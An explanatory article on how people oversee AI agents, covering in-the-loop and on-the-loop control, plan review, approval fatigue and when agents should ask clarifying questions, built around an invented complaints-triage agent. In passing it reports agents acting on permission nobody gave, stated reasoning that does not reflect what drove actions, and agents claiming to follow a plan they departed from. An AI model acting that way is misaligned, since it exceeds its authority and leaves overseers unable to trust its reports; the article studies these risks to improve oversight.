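# Human involvement in AI systems: shaping how they interpret tasks and evidence without slowing the work

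## Where a person can stand in an AI system's work

Human involvement in AI systems means the ways people direct, check and correct an AI system while it works for them. The spread of agents has made the subject pressing. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, web pages and commands, without a person telling it what to do at each step. A chatbot, by contrast, produces one reply to a query.

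If people have too little contact with an AI agent, nobody corrects it when it misreads its task, but if they have too much, the work waits for them and they begin to approve it without looking. These effects depend largely on where in the work the contact happens, so this section goes through the work step by step.

### How an agent works through a task

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a firm that sells household appliances receives 2,000 complaints a day. It instructs an agent to read them and flag those that report a safety problem. The agent drafts a plan, perhaps to open each complaint, look up the product's repair history and send anything dangerous to the safety team. It then takes an action, such as opening a complaint about a kettle, and receives a result, in this case the customer's text. It uses that text to choose its next action, which might be to search the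 repair records for the same model, flag the complaint or move on to the next one. This cycle of action and result repeats until the work passes the agent's own test for being finished.

Some agents use separate models to plan, act and evaluate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that communication between these models can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. It adds that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

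The firm's instruction leaves a lot open. To act on it, the agent needs an interpretation, which here means a working idea of what the person is asking for, what counts as done, and what counts as evidence. The agent may never write this interpretation down, but its actions depend on it.

The first question is what the firm is asking for. A customer writes that her kettle's handle came loose while she was pouring, and that she caught it in time. A lawyer preparing for claims might want only complaints about injuries, while an engineer looking for faults would want every near miss like this one, since the next customer may not catch the kettle. The agent could also treat the work as done once it has opened every complaint, or only once it has checked each doubtful one against the repair records.

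The evidence is harder to interpret. Suppose an unsigned complaint alleges that a toaster caught fire, while a technician's repair record for the same model notes a scorched cable. The technician examined the product, and the anonymous writer may be mistaken or malicious, which is a reason to give the repair record more weight. But repair records exist only for products that customers sent in, and a burned toaster was probably thrown away, so an agent that discounts unsigned complaints will miss some fires. If it takes them all at face value, it will overwhelm the safety team with false alarms.

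These are choices for the firm. If the firm does not make them, the agent makes them by default when it interprets the task, and applies them to every complaint. For example, if 40 of the day's 2,000 complaints describe near misses, an agent that takes "safety problem" to mean "injury" will leave out all 40, and it will leave out near misses again the next day.

### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the thinking about where to put the person comes from work on remote-controlled machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It pays particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in to redirect it or take over. An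 operator might record the motions for unscrewing a nut, start the routine with a button, and take the controls if the arm went wrong.

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) used "man on the loop" as another term for supervisory control. The Air Force was drawn to the idea partly because it expected aircraft that could act with little human input to greatly shorten decision time.

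The debate over autonomous weapons then settled the vocabulary. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates "human in the loop" with the US Defense Department's semi-autonomous weapons and "human on the loop" with its human-supervised ones, whose operators can monitor and halt an attack.

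However, Human Rights Watch classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons but thought oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

The term "human in the loop" can now refer to any of several roles. Mitchell and colleagues trace three that have converged on the user of an agent, who is also trying to get work done. The duty to prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, the duty to authorize consequential actions comes from autonomous weapons, and the practice of using people's responses to train the system further comes from machine learning.

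*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer, causal test. A human is in the loop if the system must wait for that person's decision before it can produce any output. A human is on the loop if the system runs by itself while the person watches and can stop or redirect it.

Requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto have different effects when the person does nothing, though the two can look almost identical. A well-known scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves at level 5, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the scale treats a change of kind as one more increment. Suppose a clerk at the appliance firm has to approve each flag before it reaches the safety team. If she goes to lunch, the flags wait. If she instead watches a screen and can withdraw flags, they go through without delay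 while she is at lunch, including the agent's mistakes.

A person can be in the loop without paying attention. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading is still in the loop, because the work can't proceed without the sign-off, however routine it becomes. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) says that a supervisor on the loop steps in on her own judgment, not at the system's request. She therefore has to notice trouble without being prompted.

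One person can hold both positions in the same system. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory on-the-loop control. Before the system acts, the person limits what it may do, and can revise those limits after seeing how it behaves.

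US weapons policy also lets people exercise judgment in advance. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the policy requires human judgment over the use of force but not a human in the loop. Someone must judge the conditions in which the weapon will be used and decide to deploy it, but it may then run without further human control.

The term "human in the loop" is still used loosely. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies it to a whole arrangement in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high-risk cases and matters of context. By Baum and Laux's test, people in that arrangement are in the loop only for the decisions that wait for them. It is therefore safer to ask whether a person is in the loop for a particular decision than for a system as a whole.

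### Four stages, and the one where approval comes

The loop terms describe what happens if a person does nothing, but not which part of the work the person touches. For that, the older framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is more useful. It distinguishes four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision, and carrying it out. Within a single system, designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

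| Stage | What the complaints agent does | What its interpretation affects |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Opens complaints, searches repair records | Whether it consults the repair records at all |
| Analysing information | Works out what happened and how credible the report is | Whether a loose handle is a safety problem, and how much an unsigned complaint counts |
| Choosing a decision | Selects "flag" or "do not flag" | Little that the analysis has not already settled |
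| Carrying it out | Sends the flagged complaint to the safety team | Almost nothing |

The agent forms its interpretation mostly in the first two stages. Once it has classed the loose handle as a minor defect, the decision not to flag it follows almost automatically. Approval requests usually come at the last stage, when the system pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse one specific action, such as sending a message, deleting a file or running a command. Asking at that point is a sensible way to prevent damage, but it is a poor way to discover that the agent has misread the task.

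A person who approves an agent's actions can catch a complaint that the agent wrongly flags, but not one that it wrongly passes over. For example, the clerk rightly approves a request to send a complaint about a smoking toaster to the safety team, though she can't tell from the request whether the agent checked the repair records. She receives no request about the 40 near misses because the agent proposes no action on them, so she would miss them even if she judged every request correctly.

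Attaching the agent's reasons to each request would help, but only up to a point. Baum and Laux observe that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the system or through it. Their example of independence is breast cancer screening, where software flags likely abnormalities and a radiologist then reviews the image and considers the patient's history. A clerk who opens the original complaint is similarly independent, but one who reads only the agent's two-line summary will miss the loose handle if the summary omits it, and so adds little as a check. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions.

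An agent repeats these stages at every step, so they are less distinct than in the table. Opening a file, for example, is both an action and a way of acquiring information. If the agent asked permission to search only the firm's injury reports, an alert clerk could infer that it was about to leave out near misses. An approval request can therefore expose a misreading, if it comes early enough and the person reads it with the purpose of the task in mind. Most requests about individual flags don't give the clerk a chance to notice one.

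If the clerk read all 2,000 complaints herself at thirty seconds each, it would take her nearly seventeen hours. Flags would reach the safety team late, or she would stop reading properly, a decline that Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If she checked only once a month, about 1,200 near misses would go by between checks. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. They wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. For the complaints agent, that means counting what the clerk's attention corrects. In the minute it takes to check two complaints, she could tell the agent that near misses count, and if the agent applies the rule properly, it will read every later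 complaint differently.

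## Reviewing the plan and approving the action

The clerk can correct the agent most easily before it starts work, but first she has to see how it has understood the task. Many agents therefore write out a plan and wait for a person to read and correct it. This step is called plan review.

### From instruction to action

The agent first turns the firm's instruction into a goal. Suppose, as before, that it looks only for injuries. The goal brings assumptions with it: a complaint without an injury is about quality, and the repair records are useful only for confirming how an injury happened. The agent then drafts a plan:

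1. Open each complaint and note whether it reports an injury.
2. If it does, look up the repair records for that product.
3. Send the complaint to the safety team.
4. At the end, check that every complaint with an injury has a flag.

Each step follows sensibly from the one before. When the agent opens the complaint about the loose kettle handle, it notes that there was no injury and moves on without looking up the repair records, so it doesn't learn that technicians have already refitted the same handle on six other kettles. The final check also looks for injuries, so it can't reveal the mistake. The agent reports that it has finished the task as it defined it, but it has left out 40 near misses.

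The clerk can prevent this by adding near misses to the first step and having the agent revise the rest. She can also supply facts the agent lacks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent reasonably plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. Sometimes a missing fact makes the whole plan unworkable. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, one of whom had received a plan that overlooked a network restriction buried in another team's documentation.

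Without a plan, an agent may also interpret one task in several ways. One of 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it, and decided differently hours later. An agent can misread its authority too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had mistaken routine instructions for permission that nobody had given them.

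Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues' open-source research system, asks a question if the request is unclear and then shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and must accept the plan before the work starts. During the work, the system asks separately for approval of high-stakes actions. Its designers hypothesized that joint planning would expose ambiguity early, let users add what they know, draw on their skill at planning, and allow them to watch less closely afterwards. The last hypothesis is the most doubtful, since it assumes that the agent will keep to the plan.

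### What a person's answer can change

How much a person can change depends on what the system does with the person's answer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine follows fixed rules, but at certain points it consults an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is the person. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to stop the machine does not count.

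| Arrangement | Real queries | What the person can change | The clerk's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Whether the work goes on or stops | Accepts or rejects the finished list of flags |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The final choice | Picks one of three lists that the agent has prepared |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The goal, the method and the result | Corrects the plan, answers questions, and revises the rule after seeing some flags |

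In mathematical terms, the machine in the first row computes a total function: the input alone determines the output, unless the person stops the work. The second row is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the problem into a single question and the person's answer is the output. The third is a Turing reduction, in which the machine can query the person repeatedly and compute between answers. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three with a route planner. It could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver on everything from the destination to the number of stops.

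This classification differs from Baum and Laux's causal test, which counts a person as in the loop if the system waits for them. A clerk who must sign off the finished list passes that test but is only a trivial monitor. The same is true if she answers an approval request and refusing it only ends the work. If the agent responds to a refusal by trying another route, her answer affects the result, though the agent may not learn what she objected to. Plan review can be just as limited if the only choices are "accept" and "cancel". It becomes involved interaction when her corrections change the plan and she can correct it again.

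In principle, a single choice among finished results can replace many earlier questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish 2^20 cases, so the system could ask nothing and present 1,048,576 finished results instead. No person could read that many, which is a practical reason to ask about the goal early.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, but they find weaknesses in all three arrangements. A trivial monitor is prone to fatigue and may lack the courage to stop the process. Endpoint action depends heavily on what the system shows at one moment. Involved interaction can wear people out, and many small exchanges may barely change the result. It also makes responsibility harder to assign. If the clerk has answered twenty questions and the agent still misses a fire, it may be hard to tell which answer or intervening computation was at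 fault.

### Who makes the decisions in practice

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people divide decisions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It classed each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (matters such as which files to change and which commands to run), then attributed it to the user or to Claude.

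On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. It took about 16 per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

Users with more expertise got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here means knowing the task well, not knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong. Other differences between the sessions explain part of the gap. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work,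 the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with about 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

Expert sessions also went better. The strictest measure, verified success, required both a judgment that the user had achieved their aim and hard evidence such as passing tests. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novice sessions and 15% of expert sessions met it. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without writing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to direct an agent fairly well.

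These figures depend on how a model classified transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records and found, for example, that over 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. That supports the labels for types of work more than the labels for who made each decision, and the company acknowledges that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. It also could not see whether anyone later used the results. The link between expertise and success may also be partly circular. The classifier rated users as more expert if they tended to correct Claude rather than be corrected by it, so a session that was going badly could make its user look like a novice.

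The 70% figure may also overstate how much users control the agent's interpretation. A classifier can list only the decisions it finds in a transcript. If an agent took "safety problem" to mean "injury" without saying so, the classifier might find no decision to attribute to anyone.

### Why users reject more plans than permissions

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers that many people approve individual actions by reflex and review plans more carefully. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, but the inference is plausible. In the company's trial with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a dangerous command.

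But the gap has other possible explanations. Plans may be worse than actions. Anthropic grants that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those. Plans may also be easier to judge, since they describe in ordinary language what the user will get, while a command can be cryptic. And people can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because seeing it written down has changed their minds.

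A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose it combines 16 separate choices and a user would object to each 3% of the time, the same rate as for permission requests. If the objections are independent, the user will reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16). The whole gap in rejection rates could then arise even if users review each choice no more closely than they review a permission request.

Rejection rates also vary between tools. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another coding system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. To compare the quality of review, researchers would have to plant known errors in both plans and permission requests, then count how many errors people catch and how many sound proposals they reject. The 39% does show that users often treat a plan as something they can refuse. This is useful because a user who rejects a plan can explain what was wrong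 with it before the agent acts.

### Experiments on planning with the user

People can review a plan and still miss its flaws. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 online participants work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or setting an alarm. Three of the six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither.

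The clearest failure involved two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Every run with the unedited plan failed, yet 80–89% of the participants who could not edit the plan said they trusted it to produce the right outcome. Among those who could edit it, the success rate was only 10–13%. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing even when they were wrong.

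Editing also damaged plans that were already correct. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened and 75% when participants could edit the plan but not the actions. On average, involving participants in planning slightly lowered plan quality and raised their mental load and frustration.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and an artificial rule about steps that participants had to learn from a tutorial. Participants also worked from a complete written task, so unlike the clerk, who knows why the firm wants the complaints flagged, they had no private knowledge or preferences to add. Those are much of the reason for consulting a user. The results are good evidence that people can trust a neat plan more than it deserves, but weaker evidence that users generally make plans worse.

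Felder and colleagues ran a newer test with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Sixteen participants, most of them professional developers, each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one in the agent's ordinary plan mode and one in Waypoint, the researchers' own tool. A Waypoint plan separates assumptions that the existing code supports from unsupported ones. It also lists the alternatives the agent rejected and includes a test for each stage. Reviewers can comment on any passage and send the plan back.

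With Waypoint, the average time for review and revision, including the agent's own revision time, rose from 8.2 to 18.0 minutes. Participants made fewer requests about how the plan was presented, but more requests for tests or evidence (20, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode) and more corrections or additions to what the software should do (15, compared with 7). For example, one participant asked for deleted bookmarks to stay recoverable for 30 days, with a display of the days remaining, which an agent could hardly have guessed.

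It is less clear that the participants understood the plans better. They reported more control and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly higher on a short quiz about the code and the plan. With 16 people and three questions per plan, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a better display may increase confidence more than comprehension. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a 24-person study of a plan mode for spreadsheet agents, found that planning changed how people exchanged information with the AI and improved their view of the collaboration. Neither result shows that participants caught more errors.

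Planning also didn't affect whether the finished software passed the researchers' tests. Agents implemented all 32 plans and built 16 more versions without a plan, and every version passed. But the tests were narrow, and one version passed without the web and mobile changes in its plan.

Ten extra minutes is a lot for a small repair, and some participants said they would skip Waypoint for those, but it is very little for the complaints agent, whose plan governs 2,000 decisions a day. The clerk still has to spend the time on the right part of the plan. In Felder and colleagues' earlier interviews, six of the ten practitioners said they skimmed or rushed plan reviews, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes later. If an agent asks people to approve every minor plan, they may get used to skimming and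 skim the important plans too.

### When the work departs from the plan

Even a carefully reviewed, good plan only describes what the agent intends to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. These developers rarely watched agents work, so they could easily miss a departure from the plan. Most of them worked at one large technology company, but they were experienced users, and less experienced users may well rely on plans in the same way.

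In an experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 runs with a high-quality plan still produced the wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. In the travel task, the agent had a correct plan but often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Letting participants correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Better planning could not have produced this gain, since the plan was already correct. Newer models make fewer such errors, so the one-in-three failure rate is weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

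Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied departures from plans on a much larger scale, in 21,120 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Nothing forced the agents to follow it. The researchers scored compliance as the geometric mean of three numbers:

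compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls if the agent adds kinds of work outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases in the right order and added nothing, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

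The four models varied widely in how closely they followed the plan. Some skipped phases or changed their order, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate. Removing it lowered the success rate for all four models, but a bad plan could be worse than no plan. A reviewer's mistaken correction can therefore misdirect an agent that would otherwise have succeeded.

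Departing from a plan is not always a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. Some agents failed to fix bugs with a plan but fixed them without one, because the plan had led them to write a faulty test and then act on its results. The plans were general-purpose ones that came with the software, not ones a user had corrected, and the models were well short of today's best. The study shows that agents do not always follow plans, but it does not measure how often a current agent ignores a user's correction.

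Felder and colleagues came closer to measuring that by following 51 specific requests that participants had added to their plans and that the agents could carry out. With Waypoint, the agents fulfilled 31 of 33. In the ordinary plan mode they fulfilled 11 of 18, and six of the seven failures concerned promised tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is rough. Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against the plan and keep evidence for each item, which probably accounts for some of the difference. This extra work raised the average implementation time from 15.0 to 21.7 minutes and the average cost from $3.29 to $4.15.

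*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that some took the simpler precaution of keeping the plan visible throughout the work instead of relying on the agent to remember it. But an agent can still report that it followed the plan when it didn't. After adding near misses to the plan, the clerk could mix ten known examples from last month into the day's complaints and check whether the agent flags them. If it misses the loose handles again, she will know that it isn't applying her correction, even though the plan includes it.

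## When the system should ask what the person meant

A plan shows the clerk how the agent has understood the task, but she has to spot any mistakes in it herself. A clarifying question shows her which part the agent is unsure about. She can answer "Should I flag complaints where nobody got hurt?" faster than she can check a four-step plan, and her answer would cover all 40 of the day's near misses. But an agent that asked about everything it was unsure of could take up more of her time than it saved, so it needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

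### A rule for asking or going ahead

The standard approach is to weigh the expected harm of a wrong guess against the disruption of asking. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if not. LookOut weighted these values by the probability of each case and chose the option with the highest expected value. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, acted above the higher one, and asked in between.

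An agent with a task to finish can't do nothing, so it has to choose between asking and going ahead on its default reading. Let p be the chance that the default reading is wrong, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of the interruption. Going ahead costs p × L on average. Asking costs c whatever the person replies, and nothing more if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

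p × L > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c/L. This is Horvitz's upper threshold, the one between asking and acting, with every value written as a loss.

Suppose the complaints agent takes "safety problem" to mean "injury", and there is a 30% chance that the firm wants near misses too. If the agent guesses wrong, staff will spend 300 minutes finding and reprocessing what it left out. If it asks, the clerk will need 10 minutes to put down her work, check with the safety team and reply. Going ahead would therefore use an average of 0.3 × 300 = 90 minutes of staff time, compared with 10 for asking, so the agent should ask. The same is true whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 10/300, or about 3.3%. The 300 minutes also don't account for harm to customers, such as a scald caused by a loose handle that nobody heard about.

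The agent must also name its results file. There is a 2% chance that the clerk wants a different name. Renaming the file would take five minutes, and answering a question about the name would take one. The expected loss from not asking is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 minutes, against 1 minute for asking, so the agent should pick a name and carry on.

A real agent would have only rough estimates of these quantities, but these are often enough. Here, the agent should still ask even if the expected loss from missing the near misses were an eighth of the figure above. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on each outcome. And an agent can sometimes reduce p without asking anyone, for example by checking whether last month's flags included near misses.

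The rule's weakest assumption is that asking always prevents the mistake. The clerk may not know the answer, or the agent may misapply it. If asking prevents the mistake only a fraction q of the time, the condition becomes q × p × L > c. The question about near misses is then worth asking if q is above about 11%. If the clerk can't know the answer, q is zero and asking only wastes her time.

### When the person is busy or away

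How much an interruption disrupts someone depends on what they are doing. Horvitz argued that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the system should be surer before it acts. The person's absence matters even more if the agent stops work until it gets an answer. Suppose the clerk is in a two-hour meeting and each minute the agent sits idle costs the firm as much as a minute of her time. Then c rises from 10 minutes to 130, which is more than the expected loss of 90, so under the rule the agent should guess, even though its guess is no more likely to be right than before.

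The agent usually has better options than waiting or guessing. If the user did not respond to a question from LookOut, the program withdrew its offer after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want it. The complaints agent can send its question and keep working on whatever the answer won't affect. Both readings of "safety problem" include injuries, so it can flag the injuries and leave the near misses until the clerk returns.

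The agent can also proceed on a stated, reversible assumption, such as "I treated near misses as out of scope and put the 40 I found in a separate list." If that is wrong, the clerk reads the list and forwards it, which takes 20 minutes at 30 seconds per complaint. The expected loss falls from 90 minutes to 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent no longer needs to ask. Horvitz likewise recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of inventing an appointment. A stated assumption protects the clerk only if she reads it while she can still undo the result. It would not help if the agent had already emailed the customers or deleted the complaints, and risky actions like those may need to go to a person in any case.

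Batching questions reduces the time each one takes. Suppose the clerk needs eight minutes to get back into her own work after any interruption and two minutes to answer each question. Five separate questions would take 50 minutes of her time, but five asked together would take 18. Batching also makes more questions worth asking. A question that would save five minutes on average is worth adding two minutes to an interruption that is happening anyway, but not worth a separate 10-minute interruption. However, the agent can batch only the questions it can foresee, and some will arise only when it opens an unusual complaint.

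Some evidence favors asking early. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents built software for a simulated client. In one workflow they asked all their questions before writing any code, and in the other they could also ask while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects when it asked first and 26% when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 39% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. The comparison covered only two models, neither among the strongest in the study, and a better agent might handle late answers well.

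### How much asking helps

Researchers can estimate the value of clarification by removing information from a task and measuring how much an agent recovers by asking. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 real reports of software problems in three ways, leaving out different kinds of information. They tested an agent on 700 of the rewritten reports, and it succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when the reports were complete.

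To find out which information mattered most, they calculated Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one kind of information across the possible combinations of the others. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, scored highest at 0.183. Implementation details scored 0.098, and descriptions of what the program should have done scored 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative, but it makes sense because an error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty code.

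As the number of questions rose, the agent's success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. Someone who reports a bug can usually say which version of Python they have, but not what state the program's cache was in. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask answerable questions about the most influential kinds of information. On 250 reports, the agent's success rate was about the same with CLARITI's questions (36.8%) as with GPT-5's (35.6%), but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. A version trained without the reward for answerability reached only 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing.

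SWE-Clar tests larger jobs, with 100 tasks drawn from software projects that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The agent receives an incomplete request, asks the client questions until it decides it has enough information, and then builds the software alone.

| Agent | No questions | After asking | Complete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed OSS 36B, with CLARITI's questions (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
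| GPT-5.6 Luna (Li and colleagues) | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Li and colleagues) | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking helped much more in SWE-Clar, probably because the agents were very unlikely to guess the missing details. These could include how to start the software and the format of its input and output. A sensible program that differed on any of these would fail the tests, so p in the rule was close to 1.

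Even so, the agents stopped asking too soon. Across nine models, the client had fully explained an average of only 34–54% of the initially hidden requirements when the agent ended the conversation. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents on requirements the client had fully explained, 3–6% of the answers were still wrong and another 2–15% were incomplete.

### Asking only what would change the result

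A question can produce information without improving the work. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive would help the agent choose, whereas asking which airline she prefers would only reveal something about her. In the paper's mathematical version, an agent must predict a coin flip and can learn either the flip itself or an unrelated number from 1 to 8. The number carries three bits of information and the flip only one, but learning the number leaves the agent's chance of success at 1/2, while learning the flip raises it to 1.

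CLEAT therefore trains an agent on what each question adds to the outcome. It takes a conversation at a certain point, with a fixed hidden goal, and runs the rest of the task several times. In some runs the agent first asks a chosen question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something of its own. The value of the question is

value = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

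A small model learns to predict this difference. The finished system considers several questions and asks the user the one with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague instructions with complete ones. After training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. It judged correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, up from 65.74% before training. It was better at recognizing vague instructions than at getting all the missing details, and its questions recovered about 68% of those details, weighted by importance.

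CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only where the benchmark sets one, and otherwise gives no weight to the user's time. It therefore learns only the benefit side of the ask-or-act rule and can ask whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. To use it with the clerk, the firm would have to raise that threshold to match the burden of interrupting her.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the answer to a question would change what a program does. It drafts many possible questions about a request and discards any that are irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and generates three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs. For each input, it treats an answer's result as stable if at least two of that answer's three programs agree. CONTRA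 keeps the question if the two answers lead to different stable results on any input.

The complaints agent could do something similar by sorting 100 complaints twice, once flagging only injuries and once flagging near misses too. About 2% of complaints are near misses, so there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) that the sample contains at least one and the two lists differ. If they differ, the agent can show the clerk the complaint about the kettle with the loose handle and ask whether it belongs on the list.

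Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three other methods on 499 programming tasks, 80 of which needed no clarification. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the method's questions that matched the benchmark's list of key questions with the share of the listed questions the method asked. Averaged over four models, CONTRA scored 41.20%, compared with 27.32% for the best alternative.

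The finished programs improved much less. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the key questions, up from 15% when it decided for itself whether to ask, but the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. One likely reason is that the model often guessed correctly without asking. Even an important question may not be worth asking if the default reading is nearly always right.

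### What simulated users leave out

In all four experiments, an AI model or a prepared set of answers stood in for the user. A simulated user has the full requirements in writing, replies at once and never gets tired of questions. In SWE-Clar, a second model also checked each of the simulated user's replies before the agent saw it. This second model sent back the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and 46% of those went from wrong to right. Nobody would check the clerk's replies, and she may not yet know what she wants.

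These experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about the benefit of asking but very little about the burden on the person answering. Three questions are presumably less trouble than five, but the experiments can't show whether the clerk would answer the third as carefully as the first, or how long she would take to answer any of them.

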